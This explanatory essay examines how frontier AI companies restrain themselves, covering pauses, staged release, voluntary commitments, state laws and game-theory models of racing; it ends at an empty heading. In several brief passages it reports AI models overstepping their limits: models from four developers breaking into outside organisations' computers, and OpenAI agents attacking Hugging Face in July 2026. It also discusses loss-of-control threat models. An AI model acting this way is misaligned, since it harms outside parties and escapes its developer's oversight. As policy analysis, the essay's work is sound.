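# Self-Regulation by AI Companies: What Corporate Restraint Can and Cannot Achieve

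## What does self-regulation by AI companies consist of?

Self-regulation means that the members of an industry write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct. In artificial intelligence (AI), people use the term more loosely. It covers most of what a developer does to limit its own models when no law compels it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, selling it only to chosen customers, or waiting before building the next one. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

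Frontier AI companies are those whose models are among the most capable in existence. There are few of them, partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

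Companies that hold back mostly give one of two reasons. The first is that people may misuse a model to attack computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. There is some evidence for this worry. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The second reason is that a system may act against its developer's instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, said that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had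 broken into the computers of outside organisations, as listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. None of these incidents was the irrecoverable loss of control that the report described, but in each one a model did something its developer had not intended.

The case for restraint depends on developers being able to increase or reduce these dangers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them, and that whether humans lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

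### What a developer can hold back at each stage

A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text (and often images and sound) from an enormous collection of examples. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a set of numbers, the model's weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Before pretraining starts, the developer can postpone it, make it smaller, or remove dangerous knowledge from the data. Once it ends, the weights exist as a file, and anyone who steals that file has the model. A company might therefore delay pretraining to improve its security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for doing so.

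Pauses at different stages of development are easy to confuse. Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a delay to a model's public release. Anthropic had also paused some releases, but that was a separate decision about models that already existed.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well, such as by producing a correct proof, a program that runs, or an answer that people prefer. The developer can choose which tasks to reward (it might leave out hacking exercises), limit how much of this training the model gets, train it to refuse certain requests, or stop the run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability have come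 increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer when in use. A company that limited only the size of its pretraining runs could still make its models more capable in both of these ways.

Developers usually alternate between this training and tests until the model meets specifications they write themselves. The tests need limits too. Google's model got into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking ability, and Meta blamed a similar incident on a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access.

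A company can use a model internally long before the public sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. They stress that it differs from a public release in more than scale. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Because only employees have access, there are no customer complaints, press reviews or tests by outside researchers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, concluded that governance of such use appeared to be absent.

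At this point, a developer can restrict which employees use the model, cut its permissions, monitor what it does, or wait. Anthropic says it delayed the full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It has also adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve future ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Fourteen days is a modest start by the standard of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

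Developers can also limit how they release a model. In a restricted release, a developer gives the model only to selected users, such as organisations that defend computer networks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Staged release is a broader term for releasing in steps, by model size or by group of users, while watching for harm.

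In a general release, anyone can use the model through a website or a programming interface, but the weights stay on the company's machines, so the developer can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also delay a release until its filters are good enough, which is the reason Amodei gave for Anthropic's pause on general releases. Other developers can still copy some of a strong model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

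A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up nearly all of this. Anyone can download the weights and run them where nobody is monitoring, and the safeguards are easier to remove. The developer cannot recall the model, so any decision to hold it back has to come before release.

Delaying pretraining postpones the creation of a new capability, while limiting release restricts who can use a capability that already exists. A company that strictly limits public access can still place few limits on its own staff.

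### Four arrangements

Companies can impose any of these limits under rules that differ in who writes them, who checks that companies follow them, and who can punish a breach.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | The company | The company, or assessors it invites | Nobody with formal power | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
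| Rules agreed among companies | The companies together | The members, or a joint body if they set one up | The joint body, if members give it the power | Standards from an industry forum |
| Voluntary commitment to a government | Companies and officials, in negotiation | Mainly the company; sometimes a government tester or an auditor | No court; officials and the public can complain | Seoul commitments (2024), White House accord (2026) |
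| Company-written rules that a law makes binding | The company, on subjects the law lists | The company, which reports to a public authority; some laws add an outside auditor | A public authority, through fines | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |

Unilateral restraint is a company's decision to hold back without any assurance that its rivals will. It needs nobody else's agreement, so a company can adopt it quickly and drop it just as quickly. Outside assessors have only a limited effect on this. Anthropic has given three organisations, including the AI evaluation non-profit METR, "employee-like access" to its models, which improves the checking. But Anthropic still writes the rules, and the assessors cannot fine it.

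The closest thing to a joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. As of April 2026, xAI had not joined. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards alongside government oversight, to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom".

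Voluntary commitments to governments have a longer record. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Five were the American developers named above (Google signing for its DeepMind unit), and the sixth was the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves, so two companies could both pass their audits having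 done very different things. Much of the other public information on compliance also comes from the companies. Anthropic, for example, publishes its own account of how it meets its voluntary commitments.

Companies still write much of the substance of the rules in the last row of the table, although these rules may look like ordinary regulation. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities require which protections. The legislature lists what the framework must cover, and each company decides what its framework says. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either state's law. Both laws leave outside audits optional, according to CSIS, whereas a bill that Illinois approved in 2026 makes them compulsory.

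The same document can belong in more than one row. A company may write a safety framework on its own initiative, then promise it to a government, and later be required by law to publish it. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. How much such a document binds the company depends on which arrangement applies as well as what the text says.

### Why a review that a company may decline is not self-regulation

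In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which developers may give the government limited access to a model for a short period before release, so that officials can test it for national security and cybersecurity risks. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It would be natural to call all this self-regulation with government help. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues against doing so. In a review, government and industry exchange information about risks. Accountability usually needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation and some way of judging whether a company's conduct matches what it promised. (BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programmes for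 American industries, so it has a stake in the distinction. The distinction holds up regardless.)

Thomas describes a fuller version of self-regulation in American stockbroking. Every brokerage firm must belong to the industry's own body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), in order to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules, subject to approval by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It examines and investigates its members, and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A firm that disagrees can appeal to FINRA, then to the Commission, and finally to a federal court. Thomas wants Congress to create the same state-backed system for AI.

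Suppose a new model scores worryingly high on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a voluntary review, the developer can decline the test, and if it agrees to it, the testers report the result and the developer decides what to do. Under the scheme Thomas proposes, a score above a set threshold triggers further tests that every member must complete before release. If the results are poor, the developer must add protections or keep the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend the model and impose a fine.

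The common threshold matters as much here as the fine. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, observes that AI companies have no shared or enforceable definition of a critical capability. Each company can change how it defines, scores or tests a risk, and outsiders then cannot tell whether a model became safer or the company merely reclassified the danger.

Voluntary review can still be useful. The testers may find a flaw that the developer is glad to fix, and BBB National Programs notes that courts and regulators often later use voluntary standards to judge whether conduct was reasonable. The government also sometimes has more power than a voluntary scheme suggests. On 12 June 2026, federal officials used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. But that power came from trade law, and the review scheme gave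 companies no advance notice of what would trigger it.

### Three questions for judging restraint

Knowing the stage and the arrangement still leaves open whether an act of restraint did any good. Three questions separate the ways in which it might fail to:

1. Did the restraint change what the company did?
2. Did that change lower the risk from that company?
3. Did it lower the total risk, once rivals are counted?

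Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws and, citing safety, sells it only to organisations that defend computer networks. If the company had too few chips to serve the general public anyway, it would have limited sales even without the safety reason.

If a company has given up selling access to a model, criminals can no longer sign up as customers, which lowers the risk of misuse. But employees may be running the model with fewer safeguards than any customer would get, and a thief could still copy the weights. Outsiders would need access to the company's internal systems to judge how much the overall risk has fallen.

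The third question depends on what everyone else does. If a rival releases an equally capable model to the public four months later, attackers have been delayed by four months, and the value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders fixed in that time. Total risk could rise if customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. It could also fall by more than the company's own share if rivals restrict their own releases too.

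Amodei claims an effect of this last kind. He argues that published safety techniques and responsible practices spread to competitors, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that Anthropic can thereby make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Establishing this requires evidence of what rivals did in response and what they would have done otherwise, not just evidence that Anthropic itself acted carefully.

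## Why would company restraint reduce risk?

Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk from AI, including the risk from companies it does not control, is one of the fullest versions of the case for restraint. It relies on five assumptions:

- Developers find out about dangers before anyone else, and can act on them faster than a legislature.
- Their choices make a large difference to how dangerous AI turns out to be.
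- Other companies copy good practice.
- A company has more influence when it is at or near the frontier.
- Developers use the time they gain to work on safety.

A company could make its own models safer even if no other company copied it. But Anthropic also advances the technology, so its argument that the world is safer with Anthropic in it depends heavily on other companies copying its safety practices.

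### Do developers find out first and act faster?

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and it can change its own rules without outside approval. Legislators are much slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He pointed out that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

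Anthropic's record gives some support to the idea that companies can act before governments do. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, in September 2023. In May 2025 it activated the policy's stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, some months before California passed SB 53. Anthropic (2026) reported in a February 2026 review of the policy that governments had moved slowly and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

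A company can also loosen its rules quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

Developers are not always the first to discover harm caused by their own systems. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report.

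Even when a company has the evidence before anyone else, it may not know what the evidence means. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it added protections anyway, as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

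### Do a developer's choices change the size of the risk?

Amodei thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

He has a reasonable case when it comes to the misuse of current models. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and it says it could do so at a reasonable cost. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, accepts on his blog thezvi that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones.

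They disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable systems, and says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, says that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that careful American companies probably cannot get the risk that low without an international agreement.

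Anthropic concedes that one company might find it impossible to provide the strongest protections in its earlier policy. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that securing a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A single developer can therefore do a good deal to stop a malicious customer, but much less to stop a determined intelligence service.

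### The race to the top

A company that spends money and time on safety might lose business to one that does not. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety.

The phrase is easy to misread, and in November he tried to clarify it. He means showing that a practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to get other companies to adopt it, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also expects detailed risk reports to help the public and officials ask better questions of every company.

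Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

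This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it is one executive's account of his own influence, and he does not say what X was or which companies changed. Mowshowitz likes the practice but suspects that it leads the rival to overestimate how much recruits care about X. Candidates want to fit in at Anthropic, so they may cite X even if it was not the deciding reason. The rival might still adopt X because of this false impression, but such pressure would probably favour practices that candidates can easily name over less visible ones, such as good internal monitoring.

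One company can quickly copy another's commitment. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. But other things also influenced Altman. He said OpenAI had been discussing the need to slow down for weeks, and the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack.

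### Why did twelve companies publish safety frameworks?

After Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic counts both as successes for the race to the top. No law required either company to publish, and both frameworks were broadly similar to Anthropic's, so imitation is a good explanation. The British government may also have influenced them, since it had proposed seven practices that such policies should include.

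Most of the other companies published their frameworks after promising governments that they would. The Seoul commitments called on each signatory to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

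Anthropic still had some influence on the later group. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Governments then persuaded many more companies to promise frameworks of their own by a fixed date.

Despite the promise, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by late 2025. They included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the French developer Mistral and the American company Inflection among those that had not published. Companies far from Anthropic's recruits and customers may feel less pressure to copy it, but that cannot be the only reason, because the South Korean company Naver and G42, from the United Arab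 Emirates, did publish.

By 2026, companies also had a legal reason to publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

There is less evidence that employees were responsible. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing, the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so staff can evidently get their employers to take a public position. But it came nearly three years after the first framework. The signatories also wrote that each company is under intense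 competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, the race to the top may lead companies to publish policies, which requires little sacrifice, but fail to make them slow down, which requires more.

The spread of safety frameworks is also weaker evidence than the spread of good practice would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

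Companies may also copy bad practice. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave up some of the company's unilateral commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed parts of the revision but was concerned that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Does a careful company have to be in the lead?

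Anthropic calls its presence at the frontier a "calculated bet" (quoted in Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less.

But a strong competitor may make powerful AI come sooner, as Amodei admits. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

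Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy is a bad trade. In his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to build superintelligence and one to reach a higher standard of safety. A high enough safety standard might make up for the race to superintelligence, but he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate", so its rivals speed up and the best standard they can copy still does not protect anyone. He adds that a company could compete on safety while in second place in the race to superintelligence.

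Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. The history of the frameworks suggests that it can work quite well even then. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available in September 2023, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind still adopted policies similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic did not have to be in the lead for them to take notice, though it did have to be a serious competitor.

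That matters because Anthropic has done a lot to get ahead. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, lists deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team to design the company's own chips, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of choices that cost the company money: delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of those choices.

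Both lists are relevant, but neither settles the question. The answer depends on how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals and how much safer it has made them, and both effects are very hard to observe.

### Can a company judge its own risks fairly?

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how the company would find that out, and why anyone should expect it to stop. Anthropic would be judging its own main source of income. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that in September 2026 observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion.

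Some critics say Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, calls the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley argue that the leading companies could use a slowdown to preserve their lead.

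Others say the companies take the danger too lightly. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

Talk of danger may help an AI company win favourable rules, while reassurance protects its sales, so a company could be biased in either direction. Anthropic's conflict of interest is therefore a reason to give its word less weight where nobody else can check it, but it does not show that the company is wrong, or in which direction.

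One reply is that Amodei means what he says. The investor Gavin Baker, who opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands, told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere, but added that Amodei's proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. Incentives can affect sincere people too, particularly when the evidence is unclear. If a test clearly showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, any company would find the result hard to explain away. But Anthropic says its tests often do not give clear answers, and in those cases a commercial interest could tip the decision.

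A better reply is to let outsiders check the companies. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution", and he offers embedded evaluators as part of the answer. But Olson reports that sceptics object to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, and that many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies or accept free access to their models. Lifland expects many problems with giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but he still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

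### What would companies do with extra time?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Amodei says a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If a slowdown gave developers even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability,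 and they used that time to work on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

In January 2026 he wrote that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", a line that a commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes. By September he thought such evidence existed, and pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to how much AI had sped up its own development since the summer.

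The 2023 letter called on AI developers to spend a six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit, and working with policymakers on stronger oversight. This work did not require models capable of deceiving people. A participant in the 2023 debate also focused on governance in his reply to the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. He did not want a pause at that time, and thought one would be useful only if people used it to build governance that would outlast it.

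This seems to me the weakest part of Amodei's argument. He may be right about alignment research, but the letter was also about institutions, and those are still missing. In July 2026, the frontier companies' own employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down deliberately. A six-month pause in 2023 might not have produced those tools, especially as politicians had seen much less evidence of danger, but it would at least have started the work earlier.

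Some supporters also thought researchers could use a pause to study the models they already had. Opponents replied that safety research and capability research are hard to separate, so a pause would slow both. They pointed to recent progress on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from AI. This progress counts against a pause, but it also suggests that researchers could learn more from the models of the time than Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies.

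People also disagree about how harmful it would be to wait for evidence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much. She thinks society would probably start again if it later found that it had been too cautious. Amodei gives more weight to the harms of delay, including later cures for diseases and the chance that an authoritarian state develops powerful AI first.

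Even now, a delay does not guarantee that anyone will spend the time on safety. Lifland notes that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining did not stop its other research and development. He estimates that the voluntary steps of 2026 would delay dangerous capabilities by days or weeks, rather than the year or two that Amodei has in mind. A delay may also help less than it seems to, because progress could partly catch up after a pause, as another reply in the 2023 debate warned. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the most dangerous period would be shorter, with less time to react.

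Others besides AI companies could also use the time gained by a delay. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* suggests in its introduction improving security around biological laboratories, which would help regardless of what AI developers did. Outsiders could better judge whether developers were using a delay to reduce risk if they knew what the developers' researchers and chips were working on. Amodei says Anthropic devotes a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but an outsider cannot tell from this whether a delay increases that fraction.

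## What happens when one company slows down and its rivals do not?

The companies' employees described the pressure not to slow down alone in their July 2026 letter. Economists study this kind of problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models of AI races can get complicated, but a small example with invented numbers shows most of the logic.

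### A game between two companies

Two companies share a market worth 100. Each decides whether to develop its next model slowly, leaving time for safety work, or fast. If both choose the same speed, they earn 50 each. If only one goes fast, it earns 80 and the slow company earns 20. Going fast also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster costs each company L, whoever caused it. A company's expected payoff is its income minus the chance of a disaster times L.

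| What the companies do | Income | Chance of disaster | Payoff if L = 100 | Payoff if L = 500 | Payoff if L = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 50 each | 5% | 45 each | 25 each | −10 each |
| One fast, one slow | 80 fast, 20 slow | 22% | 58 fast, −2 slow | −30 fast, −90 slow | −184 fast, −244 slow |
| Both fast | 50 each | 25% | 25 each | −75 each | −250 each |

When L is 100, going fast gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does. A fast company gets 58 instead of 45 against a slow rival, and 25 instead of −2 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 25 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had gone slow, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to go slow achieves little here, because each company would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep it. For both to go slow, something has to change the payoffs. A fine of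 more than 13 for going fast would make going slow the better choice against a slow rival, and a fine of more than 27 would make it the better choice against any rival.

When L is 500, each company does best to match its rival. If the rival goes slow, going slow yields 25 and going fast yields −30. If the rival goes fast, going fast yields −75 and going slow yields −90. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, both slow and both fast, in which neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. Voluntary restraint can work here without a fine if each company is confident enough that the other will also go slow.

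When L is 1,200, a company should slow down even if its rival never does, because −244 is slightly better than −250. It doesn't need a promise from anyone to do so, but if the rival goes fast, there is still a 22% chance of disaster.

A company that slows down loses 30 in income whatever its rival does. If the rival is slow, slowing down cuts the chance of disaster by 17 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once L exceeds about 176. If the rival is fast, it cuts the chance by only 3 points, so L has to exceed 1,000. These results depend heavily on the assumption that one fast company creates nearly all the danger. If one fast company raised the chance of disaster only to 15%, slowing down would cut it by 10 points whatever the rival did. Both thresholds would then be 300, so there would be no assurance game.

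*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the more pessimistic assumption that a catastrophe hits every competitor alike, so it doesn't affect each one's decision to invest now or wait. Applying that assumption here would mean raising the 22% to 25%. A company with a fast rival would then have no reason to slow down alone, however large L was.

Companies may also disagree about L. If one thinks it is 1,200 and the other thinks it is 100, the first slows down while the second goes fast and increases its income from 50 to 80. The chance of disaster falls from 25% to 22%. L also includes only what a company itself would lose. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, but the public could lose far more in a disaster, so two companies can be in a prisoner's dilemma even when everyone else would be much better off if both went slow.

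### When do companies cooperate?

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This sounds more like an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would still go fast even with that assurance. If the companies mean what they say, a reliable way to check on each other might be enough, but if they are really in a prisoner's dilemma, they also need penalties.

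*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, argues that a company should cooperate if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from not cooperating, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. In the example with L at 500, a company does 55 better by going slow than by going fast if its rival is slow, and 15 worse if its rival is fast. It should therefore go slow if it puts the chance of a slow rival above 15/70, or about 21%. With L at 200, it would need to be about 86% sure that its rival will go slow.

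Askell and her colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** companies gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting another's restraint.
- **Shared downside:** companies lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

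These conditions affect one another. If a company shows that it trusts its rival, the rival has more reason to trust it in return, and distrust can spread the same way. Cooperation is harder when the companies are close competitors, because a small burst of speed can change who is ahead.

Companies also make these choices repeatedly, which usually helps because a company can hold back for a month, see what its rival does, and speed up again if the rival takes advantage. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single decision, since one company could get far ahead before anyone reacted.

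Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold, and it ends both companies' profits for good. They find the same three cases as in the small example. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both companies to race. When the risk is high, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. When the risk is intermediate, both are possible equilibria.

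Slowing down alone is much harder because a company that does so gives up all the profit from its own progress, while two companies that slow down together give up only the growth they would have shared. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Pacing becomes possible when the risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk passes (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, these cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so the risk has to be twice as high to rule out permanent racing as to make pacing possible.

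In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced immediately, but a company that cares only about profit would still race. Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up when it pauses, and if safety is too far behind, the leader does better to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do, so their model leaves out that companies could use a slowdown to speed up safety research.

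Researchers have used similar games in experiments. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe step takes a player 1.5 times as far as a safe one but increases the chance that the player loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for players who are either always safe or always unsafe. If always playing unsafe carries less than about a 52% chance of ruin, both players are unsafe. Above about 92%, both are safe. In between, both playing safe and both playing unsafe are stable outcomes. These thresholds are surprisingly high, given that the gamble ruins only the player who takes it. They are high because the prize is large. An always-unsafe player facing a safe opponent expects about 122 points if it avoids ruin, while the safe player expects only about 5.

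### Do pledges work without penalties?

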